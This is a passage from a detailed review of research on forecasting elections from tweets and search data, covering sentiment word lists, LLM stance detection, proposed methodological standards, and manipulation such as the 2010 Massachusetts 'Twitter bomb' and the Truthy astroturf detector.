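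The three largest errors in the tweet count, in Colorado, Delaware and Kentucky, all favoured Republicans. Ken Buck had 74% of the mentions in Colorado and narrowly lost, while Christine O'Donnell had 68% in Delaware and lost by about 17 points. Of the six candidates in these races, only Buck's opponent was a sitting senator. As with the Pirate Party, mentions clearly depended on something other than the number of supporters, and in a two-candidate race this cannot be corrected by excluding one of the candidates.

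The two methods picked the same winner in only two races, correctly in Kentucky and wrongly in Delaware. In each of the other four races, only one method was right. A researcher who chose the better method for each race after the election could have reported five correct predictions out of six.

Some of these calls were also so close that chance could have decided them. The tweet count put Harry Reid ahead in Nevada with 51.2%. If the set contained 2,600 tweets about that race, a different random sample could easily have put Sharron Angle ahead. The sentiment method put the losers narrowly ahead in Nevada and California, and another sample might also have reversed those calls. The score of three out of six therefore depends partly on which tweets the gardenhose supplied.

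### What six races can show

Metaxas and colleagues say in the abstract that the published methods were "not better than chance", but in the conclusion they say that social media data did "only slightly better than chance". The abstract better matches the results for picking winners, since three correct out of six is what coin flips would average. "Slightly better" does fit a separate check in the paper, in which the word list labelled individual tweets a little more accurately than random guessing would have.

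Both statements describe the results in these six races. It is harder to say whether the methods would do better over many races. If a method gets three out of six right, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 12% to 88%. A method that was right three-quarters of the time would still get three or fewer out of six about 17% of the time.

The test does count against the strongest claims, because a method that was right 90% of the time would do this badly only about 1.6% of the time. It is therefore hard to believe that either method, as applied here, was highly reliable in contested Senate races. But six races are too few to distinguish a mediocre method from a useless one. Even five correct calls out of six wouldn't have shown that the methods worked, because coin flips would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

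These probabilities assume that the races were independent, but five of the six weren't, because they took place on the same day, amid the same national mood, and their forecasts used tweets from the same week. If the people tweeting about politics that week leaned towards one party, all five forecasts would have leaned the same way. The six results are therefore weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

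The researchers chose races they described as "highly contested". This is reasonable, because forecasts are most useful when the result is in doubt, but it makes winners harder to pick than in a typical Senate race. Colorado ended with a gap of less than 2 points, and a good poll could easily have missed the winner there. A close result can't explain the error in Delaware, where Chris Coons won comfortably but both methods predicted he would lose by more than 20 points.

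The errors in predicted vote share are stronger evidence against the Twitter forecasts than the wrongly predicted winners. The tweet count's average error of 17 points would be bad for any forecasting method, and it missed by about 25 points or more in three of the six races. Misses that large would be almost impossible if its usual error were 2 or 3 points, as with professional polls. The evidence against sentiment analysis is weaker, because it came within about a point in two races and nearly half of its total error came from Delaware.

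In the short version of the paper, Gayo-Avello and colleagues also wrote that they found no correlation between the Twitter forecasts and the results. In the table's figures, the correlation is about 0.42 for tweet counts and −0.16 for sentiment. With only six races, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so neither figure shows a relationship. But the data don't rule one out either, since a 95% interval for the tweet count's correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.9.

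Sentiment predicted the vote shares with a much smaller average error than the other method, but its correlation with them was worse, and it was no help in telling which Democrats would do better than others.

### Incumbents, past votes and ties

Metaxas and colleagues preferred incumbency to chance as a baseline, but it applies to only three of their six races, because no incumbent was running in Massachusetts, Kentucky or Delaware. Incumbents won the other three, in Nevada, California and Colorado. The tweet count predicted two of those results correctly and sentiment predicted one. Incumbency did better than both, but a difference of one or two races is too small to prove much.

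One of the three, Michael Bennet, was an unusual incumbent because he had never won an election for the seat. Colorado's governor had appointed him to the Senate in January 2009, according to The Green Papers' *2010 Midterm Election*. His narrow win suggests that the baseline is less reliable in some races than its overall record implies. The 84.5% success rate that "How (Not) to Predict Elections" cites for 2010 includes many incumbents who faced no serious opponent. A fairer comparison would use the success rate of incumbents in contested races, which must be lower.

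The paper also mentions that many districts elect the same party for years. This suggests another baseline, which predicts that each seat will stay with the party that holds it. It can be applied to all six races and picks five winners, missing only Massachusetts, where Brown took a seat that the Democrats had held for decades. Both Twitter methods did worse than this baseline.

Gayo-Avello, a critic of Twitter-based forecasts, calculated that the past-vote baseline, which repeats the previous results, would have given an MAE of 8.85 points for vote shares in these six races. Sentiment did slightly better, at 7.58 points, which was Twitter's best result in the whole test. The tweet count's error was nearly twice the baseline's.

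It is less impressive than it sounds, because past votes were an unusually poor guide to these races. The previous winners in Massachusetts and Delaware were Edward Kennedy and Joe Biden, long-serving Democrats who were no longer on the ballot. A forecaster who knew only that the races were contested could have predicted a tie in each. That would have given an MAE of 4.1 points, a little over half the error for sentiment.

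A forecast of a tie doesn't pick a winner, but its small error helps explain why sentiment did better than the tweet count. On average, the actual results were 4 points from 50–50, the sentiment forecasts 6 points, and the tweet-count forecasts almost 17. The sentiment formula gives forecasts near 50–50 when positive and negative labels are fairly evenly mixed, and such forecasts have small errors in close races. In Kentucky, nearly all the tweets were about Paul, so his predicted 56.9% mostly reflects the word list labelling somewhat more than half of the opinionated tweets about him as positive. That figure nearly matched his share of the vote, but there is no obvious reason why it should.

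The smaller error is therefore weak evidence that the word list detected support for the candidates. Testing this would require lopsided races, where a forecast near 50–50 would be badly wrong.

### Predicting winners from Google searches

Two of the three researchers had already tested a method that worked in one election and failed in the next. In *On the Predictability of the U.S. Elections Through Search Volume Activity* (2011), Lui, Metaxas and Mustafaraj tested whether the candidates people searched for most on Google won their races. They used data from Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term, for the congressional elections of 2008 and 2010.

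They sorted the races by whether Google Trends had data for both candidates or only one, and looked separately at highly contested races. *Predicting U.S. elections through search volume in Google Trends*, from The Journalist's Resource, gives the percentage of winners that the searches predicted correctly in each group.

| Group of races | 2008 (%) | 2010 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data for one candidate, all races | 70 | 52 |
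| Data for one candidate, highly contested races | 81 | 39 |
| Data for both candidates, all races | 43 | 40 |
| Data for both candidates, highly contested races | 33.3 | 39 |

For the group in which the method picked 81% of winners in 2008, Metaxas and colleagues give 34% in 2010, not 39%. Both 2010 figures are worse than chance.

A researcher who had looked only at that group in 2008 could have published an impressive result, much better than chance and covering the races people cared about most. It still wouldn't have beaten simply predicting that incumbents would win, since they won 91.6% of their races that year. Anyone who relied on the method two years later would have been wrong most of the time.

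A method that usually picks the loser can be useful if it does so consistently, because one can predict that the other candidate will win. In races with data for both candidates, the more searched-for candidate lost more often than not in both years. This might reflect a real tendency to search for candidates who are in trouble. But among contested races with data for only one candidate, the pattern reversed between the two elections, so nobody could have known in 2010 which way to interpret the search data.

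The search study suggested that the method lacked information about the sentiment behind a search. Someone who looks up a candidate may be a supporter, an opponent or someone who has just heard about a scandal. *Can electoral popularity be predicted using socially generated big data?* (2013) adds that elections full of new faces probably prompt more searches than contests between familiar candidates. People have less reason to look up a senator they've known for twenty years, even if they plan to vote for her. If that's right, a high search count could reflect curiosity about a challenger in a race that the familiar incumbent wins.

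The results from search data have an advantage over the six Senate races because they cover two elections and many more contests, but they aren't direct evidence about tweets. They show that a method can perform well above chance in one election and below it in the next, even when the researchers and the procedure stay the same. The German tweet count had passed a test in only one election.

### The proposed standards

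Metaxas and colleagues ended with a set of standards for anyone who wants to predict elections from social media. They considered three of them necessary and the fourth optional:

- The method should be an algorithm, fixed in every detail before the election.
- The analysis should allow for the fact that people can manipulate social media data, unlike data on natural phenomena.
- The researchers should have a testable theory of why and when the method works, and it should beat a sensible baseline.
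- They could learn from professional pollsters, who try to draw an unbiased sample of likely voters.

Fixing the method beforehand is the easiest of these requirements to meet and probably the most useful. Researchers will always find reasons to adjust a method to a particular election. Metaxas and colleagues cite the sociologist Duncan Watts, who argued that such adjustments all seem obvious afterwards. In Massachusetts, a rule to stop collecting tweets on the day before the vote would have removed the tweet count's false success without any argument about motives.

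Candidates can undermine a forecasting model even without deception. Metaxas and colleagues gave the example of the model by Livne's team, which relied on features of the candidates' own tweets. Once candidates learn which features go with winning, they can change how they tweet, and the features that improved predictions in 2010 might then stop working. Deliberate deception, such as fake accounts, is a more serious threat. Metaxas and colleagues also noted that the Livne team's paper claims 88% accuracy but reports only 49 correct predictions out of 63 races, or 77.7%, when the team applied the technique.

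When Gayo-Avello summarised the standards in his May 2012 survey and again in his later meta-analysis, he replaced manipulation with demographic differences between Twitter users and the population. Both problems are real, but they need different remedies. Weighting might correct for having too many young people in the data, but it can't correct for a hundred accounts run by one campaign worker.

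Metaxas and colleagues treated their advice about pollsters as optional because they allowed that a good forecast might be possible some other way. But most of their argument about why the methods failed concerns sampling, and they saw no way to draw a proper sample from Twitter. If any method could meet their standards, it would have to work for some reason other than representing the voters. Tumasjan's group tried to supply such a reason with its information-market theory.

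The standards also apply, at least in part, to negative results. Metaxas and colleagues devised their vote-share formula themselves and ran it after the elections. They had no obvious interest in making it fail, and they reported its near-perfect result in Massachusetts. But another formula might have given different winners, and their test can't show that all uses of sentiment would do as badly.

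### Whether a forecast needs an explanation

The demand for a theory is the most debatable of the standards. Metaxas and colleagues objected to treating social media as a "black box" that may give the right answer without anyone knowing why. One could reply that a forecast only has to be right. If someone published predictions before every election, never changed the method and kept picking the winners, it would be unreasonable to ignore the predictions just because nobody understood why the method worked.

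The researchers' own baseline supports this reply. They recommended predicting that the incumbent will win because incumbents have historically won about nine races in ten, and they offered no theory of why. Familiarity and easier fundraising are plausible explanations, but the baseline's long record would make it just as good a guide if nobody had thought of them.

Such a record takes a long time to build. Even a method that made no mistakes would need 29 correct predictions in a row before a rule that is right 90% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well. A single congressional election has more than enough races for that, but they share the same week of news and the same users, so a method can get most of them right for a reason that won't apply next time. Google searches seemed to predict a whole group of races well in 2008 and then failed in 2010.

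A track record therefore has to cover several elections, and these come two years apart in the United States. Twitter could change completely in that time. O'Connor and colleagues found that the number of messages grew fifty-fold during 2008 and 2009 alone. If a method had succeeded for ten years, most of its successes would have come from an earlier version of the platform, with different users and habits. An explanation of why the method worked would help forecasters judge whether the old record still applied.

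In their work on consumer confidence, the sentiment of tweets predicted future polls poorly in 2008 and early 2009, but much better from the middle of 2009. The researchers suspected that Twitter's users had become more representative, but they couldn't be sure. The choice of keyword mattered just as much. Tweets containing "jobs" had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's poll, but those containing "job" had a correlation of only 0.10. The researchers read some of the tweets and still couldn't explain the difference. Anyone forecasting with this method could not have known whether the next keyword, or the next year, would give good results.

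O'Connor and colleagues had more success in explaining another strange result. During the 2008 campaign, the number of tweets that mentioned John McCain rose and fell with support for his opponent, Barack Obama, with a correlation of 0.74. They proposed that mentions of either man increased whenever there was election news, and that most of the news that year was good for Obama. Without this explanation, the correlation would suggest that a candidate gains whenever people talk about his rival. If the explanation is right, then in a campaign where the news is mostly bad for the leading candidate, more tweets about his opponent should go with a fall in his support.

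## What a tweet about a candidate measures

The word-list sentiment method works only if software can identify which candidate a tweet's writer supports. In the six Senate races, the method had a smaller average error than tweet counts. To find out why, Metaxas and colleagues used the Massachusetts data to check how accurately it classified individual tweets.

### Tweets labelled by hand

The researchers kept only people who gave a location in the state and had posted exactly one tweet in the collection, so that each person counted once. This left 2,259 tweets. They read each one and marked it as supporting a candidate, opposing a candidate or neutral. They compared these labels with the word list's, which should have been positive for support and negative for opposition.

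| Researchers' label | Word list: positive | Word list: negative | Word list: neutral | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Coakley | 240 | 72 | 213 | 45.7 |
| Supporting Brown | 216 | 45 | 254 | 41.9 |
| Opposing Coakley | 70 | 67 | 105 | 27.7 |
| Opposing Brown | 124 | 76 | 150 | 21.7 |
| Neutral | 249 | 82 | 296 | 47.2 |

Metaxas and colleagues give the accuracy as 36.85%, the plain average of the five percentages in the last column. Pooling all the tweets gives 895 correct out of 2,259, or 39.6%. Random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so they called the method slightly better than random. But a program that labelled every tweet positive would have been right 46% of the time, because 1,040 of the tweets supported a candidate.

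The list did worst with criticism. Of the 592 tweets opposing a candidate, it labelled 194 positive and only 143 negative. It also rated most of a batch of smear tweets about Coakley as positive or neutral. O'Connor and colleagues, who had used the same list, found one source of error: the list includes the noun "will" as a positive word, so it also counts the verb as positive, as in "I will never vote for her". They removed this and several similar words, but it made little difference.

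The word list's errors brought the forecast closer to the result. By the researchers' own labels, 875 tweets favoured Coakley (525 supporting her and 350 opposing Brown) and 757 favoured Brown, which gives Coakley 53.6% in an election she lost. If each of these tweets named the candidate it supported or opposed, using the word list's labels in the vote-share formula gives her 47.4%, almost exactly her actual 47.6%. This happened because people criticised Brown more often than Coakley, and the list labelled much of that criticism as praise for him.

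The calculation leaves out the neutral tweets, because the table doesn't show which candidate they named. The researchers also don't report how often two readers agreed on a label. Even so, the calculation casts doubt on the sentiment method's near-perfect forecast for Massachusetts, which may have been accurate for the same bad reason.

### Tweets and the politicians people follow

Metaxas and colleagues also compared people's tweets with the politics of the members of Congress they followed. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, scores members from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal) based on their votes. The researchers collected the Twitter followers of 278 members and gave each follower the average score of the members they followed. Just over 14,000 of these followers also appeared in the Massachusetts data. If the word list worked, tweets by those who followed liberals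 should have scored as more favourable to Coakley and less favourable to Brown.

The liberal score correlated only slightly with people's apparent opinions of the candidates. The correlation was 0.09 for Coakley and −0.15 for Brown. For the difference between the two opinions, which was meant to show how someone would vote, it was −0.18. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, so even the strongest of these accounts for only about 3%.

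With 14,000 people, correlations of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. The word list's scores were related to people's politics, but far too weakly to predict how any one person would vote. The correlations may also be weak partly because who people follow is an imperfect measure of their politics. Journalists follow politicians of both parties, and many people follow their own representative whether or not they support that person.

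### Whether errors cancel out

O'Connor and colleagues expected the word list to misread many tweets, but they argued that with enough tweets the errors would cancel out and leave a good estimate of overall opinion. In a news item from his university, *Carnegie Mellon study of Twitter sentiments yields results similar to public opinion* (2010), O'Connor said, "We don't need to get the sentiment of every individual right".

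He was right about random errors that are equally likely in either direction. But suppose that software recognises 80% of candidate A's supporters and only 40% of B's, and assigns the rest to the other side. In a tied race with 1,000 supporters each, it would count 800 of A's supporters and 600 of B's as supporting A, giving A 70% of the total. Collecting ten million tweets would reduce the random error but would not correct this bias.

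In general, if A's true share is p, and the software recognises a proportion a of A's supporters and b of B's, then

estimated share = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

The estimate is exact only if the software assigns as many of A's supporters to B as it assigns B's supporters to A. Equal error rates produce this balance only when the race is tied. If the software classifies 70% of each side correctly and assigns the rest to the other side, a tied race still comes out tied, but a 60–40 race comes out as 54–46. The right candidate is still ahead, but by 8 points instead of 20.

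O'Connor's argument is stronger for tracking opinion over time, as his group did. If the rates stay at 80% and 40%, a 10-point gain for A shows up as a 2-point gain, so the Twitter measure could still correlate well with polls. But an election forecast also has to get the level of support right.

If researchers know the error rates, they can work backwards:

true share = (estimated share + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

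In the tied race, this gives (0.7 + 0.4 − 1) / 0.2, or 50%. But when the software is poor, a small mistake in its error rates changes the result a lot. If the software recognises 45% of B's supporters instead of 40%, the same estimate of 70% implies that A has 60%. Researchers would have to measure the error rates accurately on hand-labelled tweets and hope that they stayed the same for the rest.

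O'Connor and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that errors would be a problem if they were related to people's opinions, for example because some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse. Metaxas and colleagues thought that hoping for errors to "somehow" cancel was "not defensible". That goes slightly too far, since errors sometimes do cancel, but a forecaster has to check whether they do.

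### Voters who declared their choice

Gayo-Avello tested whether people's tweets about the candidates in the 2008 presidential election showed how they voted. A website called TwitVote had asked people to tweet their vote with the hashtag #twitvote. About 2,000 people in his data had done so on election day, and 86.6% of them had voted for Obama. He used four methods to predict each person's vote from their other tweets about the candidates.

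One method assumed that people would vote for the candidate they mentioned most. Another used the same word list as O'Connor's group. A third, called Vote & Flip, added rules for words such as "not", and a fourth learned which phrases went with stated voting intentions. The table compares the four methods with random guesses made in the right proportions, 86.6% for Obama and 13.4% for McCain. Precision is the percentage of a candidate's predicted voters who had actually voted for him.

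| Method | Precision, Obama (%) | Precision, McCain (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-mentioned candidate | 82.4 | 7.8 | 50.7 |
| Word list | 88.8 | 17.7 | 61.9 |
| Vote & Flip | 92.7 | 10.7 | 50.6 |
| Learned phrases | 92.3 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| Informed guessing | 86.6 | 13.4 | 76.8 |

More than four in five of the people whom the word list identified as McCain voters had voted for Obama. Gayo-Avello later cited the gap in precision, 88.8% for Obama and 17.7% for McCain, as evidence that the errors were too unequal to cancel out. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the group included so few McCain voters. Software that recognised 90% of both candidates' voters would have had a precision of only 58% for McCain in this group.

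The other figures support his conclusion better. Together, the word list's precision and accuracy imply that it assigned about 62% of these people to Obama, nearly 25 points too few, and that it correctly identified about 64% of his voters and 50% of McCain's. With those error rates, it would give Obama 64% in a group made up entirely of his voters and 50% in a group made up entirely of McCain's. Its estimate therefore depends very little on how people voted. When Gayo-Avello used it to forecast individual states, it gave Obama 62.7% in California, where he won 62.3%, and 64.4% in Texas, where he won 44.1%.

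Mentions were an even worse guide. The same arithmetic shows that when users were assigned to the candidate they mentioned most, only about a quarter of McCain's voters were classified correctly, and the rest were counted as Obama's. People evidently tweet a lot about candidates they don't support. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were fewer than 300 declared McCain voters, and people who announce their vote may tweet differently from others.

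### Learning from labelled political tweets

A general word list ignores how people talk about politics. Researchers can instead have people label some of the tweets and train software on those labels. Gayo-Avello found two early attempts at this. For the 2011 Irish election, the trained software had an error of 3.67 points, compared with 5.58 for a tweet count, but the researchers had also used poll data to train it. For that year's Dutch senate election, a tweet count did better than the trained software.

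Ceron, Curini and colleagues approached the problem of unequal errors differently in *Every tweet counts?* (2012). They used a method by the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Gary King that estimates the totals directly, without deciding whom each tweet supports. People first label a sample of tweets, which shows how often each side uses certain words. Software then estimates the mix of opinions that would produce the words found in the whole collection.

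Suppose that "jobs" appears in 60% of tweets supporting A and 20% of tweets supporting B. If it appears in 36% of all tweets, then 40% of the tweets must support A, because 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 36. The real method does this with many combinations of words at once. The labelled sample doesn't need the right proportion of tweets supporting A, but each side has to use words the same way in the sample as in the whole collection. If "jobs" appeared in 28% of all the tweets supporting B, instead of the 20% found in the sample, the correct share for A would be 25%.

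Ceron and colleagues put the method's expected error at around 3%, but this covers only how well it measures opinion in the tweets. A forecast can be further off if the people tweeting differ from the voters. For the second round of the 2012 French presidential election, they analysed 244,000 tweets and estimated that François Hollande would get 54.9%. He won with 51.6%. The last polls were closer, at between 52% and 53.5%, and a forecast of a tie would have been closer too.

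The legislative election a month later was a harder test because many parties stood. The method's mean absolute error was 2.38 points, compared with an average of 1.23 for the polls and 1.93 for the worst of them. It overestimated the far left and underestimated the National Front, a far-right party. Ceron and colleagues suggested that far-right voters were less common on Twitter or less willing to state their views there. If so, the method may have measured the opinions expressed in the tweets accurately and still predicted the result poorly.

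They also compared tweets about seven Italian party leaders with the leaders' poll ratings during 2011. The correlation was 0.93 for Silvio Berlusconi, the prime minister, but close to zero for two of the others. Across all 43 comparisons, it was 0.24. There were only five to seven polls per leader, so each leader's correlation is very uncertain. Still, tweets seem to have followed the ratings of the best-known leaders more closely than those of the others.

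### Language models as readers

Researchers now mostly use large language models for stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is for or against a particular person or policy. These models can judge a post without a word list. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites an earlier study that found GPT-4 labeled political stance and sentiment more consistently than human readers did. This shows that human labels are an imperfect standard, though consistent labels can also be wrong.

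*PolitiSky24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge what people on Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, thought of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. Software picked out up to ten relevant posts for each person, and a model classified the person as for the candidate, against the candidate or neither. Experts labeled 446 users as a test, and the best model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3, agreed with them 81.2% of the time.

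This is far better than the word list, though the tests aren't directly comparable. The researchers gave the model several posts per person, and they had chosen the test users by their hashtags, which probably made the users' views easier to identify. The model matched the experts' judgment in 91.4% of cases where they saw opposition, 75.7% where they saw support and 66.8% where they saw neither. It often mistook neutral reports of good news about a candidate for support. Rostami and colleagues attributed about a third of the disagreements to faulty reasoning, especially about sarcasm, and a quarter to posts that people could reasonably read in different ways.

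One of those posts began "I will vote for Harris. I hate Harris". The model counted the writer as a supporter, while the experts chose "neither". The model's answer is the useful one for an election forecast. Someone's opinion of a candidate can differ from their vote, so a model that matched the experts perfectly would still get some votes wrong.

Single posts are much harder to judge. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could tell if people posting on an old political forum were on the left or the right. Given one post, the models were right only 34% to 42.5% of the time. Guessing between two sides would be right 50% of the time, and the models may have scored lower because undecided answers perhaps counted as wrong. Accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 74% when the models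 also had a summary of the person's earlier posts, but such a summary doesn't help with people who tweet about politics only once.

In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a model correctly judged 31 of 35 replies to politicians' posts and 28 of 35 posts quoting the politicians. With so few cases, the true accuracy for the quoting posts could be anywhere from about 64% to 90%. Language models wrote all the replies, and real people's posts may be less clear.

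O'Connor's footnote still applies to language models. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested whether five models made different errors for different kinds of writing. On tweets about American politicians, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Dialect made little difference, with the models on average 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to recognise a stance in one dialect than in the other. How simply people wrote mattered more, with average gaps of 7 to 20 points. One model was about 40 points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in posts that used simple language. If one candidate's supporters write more simply than the other's, gaps like these could bias a forecast.

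All of these tests of real posts used models released before mid-2025. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer mistakes. Misreading posts was the most obvious fault of the 2011 methods and has been reduced the most.

### Attention and support

Even if a model classifies every tweet correctly, it measures only what people chose to write about. Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, argue that tweets about parties measure attention to politics, which is only sometimes related to support. Pollsters ask everyone the same question and make them consider their choice, whereas people tweet because they have just seen a debate, a scandal or someone else's tweet. A mention shows that they noticed something, possibly because it went badly for the party.

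Jungherr and colleagues criticised earlier studies for checking only whether tweets matched votes or polls. A good measure of support should also be distinguishable from measures of other things. Without that second check, a researcher can find a match in an election where the most popular party also gets the most attention, and conclude that tweets measure popularity.

They tested this on the German federal election of 22 September 2013. A commercial supplier provided tweets about the campaign posted from 1 July to election day, and they kept those from people who used Twitter in German, about 1.4 million tweets by 98,000 people. They compared several measures with the results of eight parties, including the Pirate Party and the AfD, a new party critical of the euro.

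They measured positive opinion in three ways. They labelled 6,479 tweets by hand, used Hopkins and King's method, and counted hashtags such as "#cdu+", which some Germans used to show approval of a party.

| Prediction | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 1.1 |
| Past-vote baseline | 3.6 |
| Tweets naming each party | 7.4 |
| Tweets with the party's name as a hashtag | 9.7 |
| Positive tweets, labelled by hand | 13.1 |
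| Positive tweets, Hopkins and King's method | 14.8 |
| "Plus" hashtags | 16.8 |

All the Twitter measures were less accurate than repeating the 2009 result, and counting only positive tweets made the error larger. Software is unlikely to be the cause, because people read and labelled the tweets behind the 13.1-point figure. All three measures of positive opinion greatly overestimated the AfD and the Pirates, whose supporters were especially active online.

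The "plus" hashtags show that enthusiasm on Twitter can differ widely from votes. The Pirates had about 23,000 of them and the CDU about 3,000, but the CDU won 34.1% of the vote and the Pirates 2.2%. The CDU also had more than 13,000 "minus" hashtags. Millions of people voted for it without tweeting their approval. Very active users also raised the counts. The AfD's nearly 25,000 "plus" hashtags came from only 1,010 people.

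Attention also explains the FDP's figures. The party had 16.6% of the mentions, slightly more than the CDU, but got only 4.8% of the vote and lost all its seats. Its mentions jumped on 15 September, when it failed to enter the Bavarian state parliament, and stayed high as people wondered whether the same would happen nationally. The tweets its poor results attracted made the party look more popular in a tweet count.

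Jungherr and colleagues then compared daily mentions with opinion polls to see whether mentions tracked changes in support, even though they didn't match its level. The correlations between each party's share of mentions and its same-day polls ranged from −0.11 to 0.20. Comparing tweets with polls from a day earlier or later did not consistently improve them. Over the twelve weeks, the Greens' poll trend fell by about 4.5 points while their share of mentions rose by about 1.6 points, and the AfD's poll trend and share of mentions both rose.

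The daily correlations are weaker evidence than the election results. The researchers describe the campaign as uneventful and say the polls moved little. When support barely changes, even a good measure of it will have a low correlation with the polls, because most of the small movements are noise. But a quiet campaign can't explain why tweets overstated the Pirates' share of the vote by so much.

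The evidence that tweets measure attention is also less complete than the evidence that they don't measure support. The researchers matched jumps in mentions with events such as the televised debate, but in this study they didn't compare the tweets with a separate measure of public attention. They accept that Twitter is an imperfect guide to public attention, since its users may care about different things from everyone else. They also note that few Germans used Twitter and that tweets could match votes more closely in countries where the same parties dominate online and at the polls.

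### The limits of better reading

One response is to ignore tweets that show only attention. According to Jungherr and colleagues, *Using sentiment analysis to monitor electoral campaigns* (Ceron, Curini and Iacus, 2015) counted tweets in which people said how they would vote, as well as tweets that expressed support or criticism and included a campaign hashtag showing the writer's side. These rules would exclude much of the talk about the FDP's defeat, and a good language model could apply them to millions of posts.

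People in the TwitVote data had stated whom they voted for, so software did not have to infer their votes. In the seven states that Gayo-Avello examined, Obama had between 77% and 98% of these declared votes, while his actual share ranged from 44% to 62%. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 35 points, compared with 13 points when the word list was applied to a larger group of users in the same states.

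The less accurate software produced the better forecast because its errors made a strongly pro-Obama group look more evenly divided. More accurate software would have better shown how that group voted, but its forecast would probably have been further from the election result.

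## Fake accounts, spam and campaign propaganda

Metaxas and colleagues argued that social media data differ fundamentally from measurements of nature because people with something to gain can alter them. They wrote that spammers and propagandists use programs to create fake Twitter accounts and tweet intensively from them, which pollutes the data for anyone trying to measure opinion. Even software that reads tweets accurately can't infer votes from these accounts, because they don't represent voters.

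A random-sample poll has some protection against this kind of manipulation because the pollster chooses the respondents, so a campaign can't add its own supporters to the sample. On Twitter, a campaign can post a hundred tweets at any time.

The temptation to manipulate a measure also grows as the measure becomes more important. If newspapers reported tweet counts the way they report polls, campaigns would have a reason to inflate them, and an earlier match between tweets and votes might disappear. Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017), in *The Fake News Spreading Plague*, describe how quickly activists manipulated Google's search results. In December 2009 Google began showing recent tweets near the top of its results. Political activists repeated the same messages to keep them recent enough to appear, and by 12 January 2010 a search for Martha Coakley brought up tweets attacking her. Google later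 dropped the feature for a few years.

### The Massachusetts "Twitter bomb"

Three days after that search, Coakley became the target of what *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes* (Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2010) calls a "Twitter bomb". On 15 January, four days before the Senate election, someone registered a website with recordings of a Coakley speech, taken out of context to suggest that she opposed letting Catholics work in emergency rooms. The same day, someone created nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes, with names such as "CoakleyCatholic". In 138 minutes, the accounts sent 573 people a total of 929 tweets, all linking to the site.

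New accounts have no followers, so hardly anyone would have seen ordinary tweets from these accounts, and they instead replied to people who were already talking about the race. Of the people they targeted, 96% had tweeted about it in the four hours between the creation of the accounts and the first replies. A quarter of the people targeted, 143 in all, retweeted the message. One was the journalist John Carney, who added "Wow! Political Tweetbots!" The researchers estimated an audience of 61,732 from the retweeters' follower counts, although many of those followers probably never saw the message.

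Twitter noticed the repetitive tweets and suspended all nine accounts, but the retweets stayed up. Metaxas and Mustafaraj discovered the attack because they were already collecting every tweet that named either candidate. According to Wellesley Magazine's *Truth in the Age of Twitter*, they had started collecting them after noticing that the candidates in a state election were trending worldwide. They then found that many of the tweets came from accounts that were only days old and kept posting the same link.

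The source of the nine accounts is less certain. Wellesley Magazine attributes them to the American Future Fund, a conservative group based in Iowa, but doesn't explain how anyone traced them. Science News refers only to "an anonymous source". The attribution is plausible, though unproven, because the group was active in the race. *Bay State Battle* (2010), from the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, criticised the group's television advertisement for its misleading use of Coakley's words "We need to get taxes up", which she said referred to the extra revenue that comes with more jobs.

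### How the two methods counted the attack

The Senate data contained 925 of these tweets. Metaxas and colleagues' word list labelled 369 of them positive, 212 neutral and 344 negative, although all of them belonged to a smear campaign. The vote-share formula counts the positive tweets for Coakley and the negative ones for Brown, which gives her 52% of the non-neutral tweets. Her share of the pre-election tweets as a whole was 46.5%, so the campaign against her slightly raised her predicted share.

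The attack would also have helped Coakley in a tweet count, because an insult that names a candidate still counts as a mention. The effect would have been small. If all 925 tweets named only Coakley, removing them would lower her pre-election share by half a point, from 53.9% to 53.4%.

Someone trying to change the forecast could have erased Coakley's lead of 7,462 tweets with about eight attacks of the same size, using tweets that named Brown instead. At their original pace, the nine accounts could have posted that many tweets in under 19 hours if Twitter had not suspended them.

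More accurate software would make a smear campaign more effective. A language model that correctly classified all 925 tweets as hostile to Coakley would count them all for Brown, whereas the word list split them almost evenly.

### Truthy, an early detection system

The Twitter bomb inspired a project at Indiana University called Truthy. *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2011) describes the project's system, which was meant to detect "astroturf", a campaign that one person or organisation runs through several accounts to look like a grassroots movement. From September 2010 until just before the midterm elections, the system scanned about 305 million tweets for political hashtags, links, user names and phrases that were becoming popular.

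For each topic, the software mapped who had retweeted or mentioned whom and calculated measures such as how many separate tweets had started the topic and how often the same two accounts interacted. The researchers concentrated on how a message spread because its wording may look ordinary, but two accounts that promote each other all day produce a different pattern from thousands of strangers sharing a news story.

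To train and test the software, people labelled 366 topics by hand and judged 61 of them deceptive. The best version was right 96.4% of the time, but labelling every topic legitimate would have been right 83% of the time. The researchers had also repeated examples to balance the two groups, turning 61 deceptive topics into 171, so the test probably included copies of topics from the training data, which could have inflated the score. Without the repeats, accuracy was 92.6%, and the software missed 16 of the 61 deceptive topics.

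Ratkiewicz and colleagues thought the campaigns had been fairly easy to detect because many of them had failed to spread. Once real people join in, they wrote, the pattern "becomes indistinguishable from an organic one". A detection system like this is therefore best at finding the campaigns that have affected the data least.

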